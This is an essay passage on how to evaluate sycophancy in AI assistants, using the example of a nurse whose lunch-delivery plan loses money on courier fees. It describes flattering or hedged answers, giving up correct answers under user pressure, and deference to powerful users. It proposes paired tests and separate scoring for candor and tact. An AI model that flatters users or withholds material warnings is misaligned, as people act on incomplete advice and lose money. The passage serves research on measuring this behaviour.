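An assistant trying to please both the operator and the nurse may be more likely to give a fourth answer: "Margins in food can be tight, so delivery costs may be worth another look at some point." *Beacon* (2025) calls this hedged sycophancy, where a model avoids open disagreement by being cautious or vague. Nothing in the answer is false, but the nurse could easily read it and still sign the lease on Friday.

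The frank answer also follows any sensible reading of the operator's instruction, because it suggests ways to rescue the business. Even if the operator had forbidden all criticism, the assistant should warn her, just as a property company's assistant should warn a tenant about a dangerous boiler.

### What an evaluation of candor should measure

Testers could turn the nurse's plan into a test of unrequested warnings. They would give an assistant a mix of sound and flawed plans, ask it only to polish the writing, and count how often it points out the flaws. They should also count false alarms, because an assistant that warned everybody would catch every flaw, but people would soon stop reading its warnings. They should note where the warning appears as well, because a sentence about the courier may come too late if it follows three pages of polished text.

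Testing whether a model stays steady under displeasure requires two versions of the same conversation, one in which the user only objects and one in which she also gives new evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures "regressive sycophancy", which is how often a model gives up a correct answer for an incorrect one when the user objects. But as *BASIL* (2025) points out, an objection may contain real evidence, and then changing the answer can be rational. If the nurse replies that everyone loves her cooking and the assistant is being negative, the assistant should not change its calculation. If she replies that the $5 is for a whole trip with ten lunches, delivery costs only 50 cents a lunch and she makes $3.50 on each, so the assistant should say it was wrong about the loss. The second version is needed to catch a model that never changes its answer, since such a model would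 do perfectly on the first.

To test whether the assistant treats powerful people like everyone else, the tester could submit the same spreadsheet in the name of a nurse, a government minister and the head of the company that made the model. The assistant should find the courier's fee each time and mention it just as plainly. Political questions are harder to test because governments differ. A fair critic who applies the same standard to all of them may have many complaints about one and few about another. The tester could make the comparison cleaner by inventing countries with identical records, one of them governed by the closest ally of the model's home country.

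Accuracy is harder to score in personal advice, which often has no right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is an attempt to measure sycophancy in such cases. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a useful rule for distinguishing sycophancy from ordinary kindness. A model is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the answer worse. Under this rule, speaking gently to a nervous nurse isn't sycophantic, but leaving out the courier's fee to spare her feelings is.

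Tact should be scored separately, because a harsh answer and a frank one can contain the same facts. Experimenters have already begun to separate criticism from rudeness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective assistant, instructed to stay respectful and helpful, with an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. A tester could go further by keeping the facts fixed and varying only the wording. Asking people which version they liked would bring back the bias toward flattery. It would be better to ask them what is wrong with the plan and what they intend to do about it, then check a week later whether they have done it.

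A developer should publish these results separately. If they were averaged, a high score for manners could offset a low one for missing the courier's fee, even though the nurse would still lose a dollar on every lunch.
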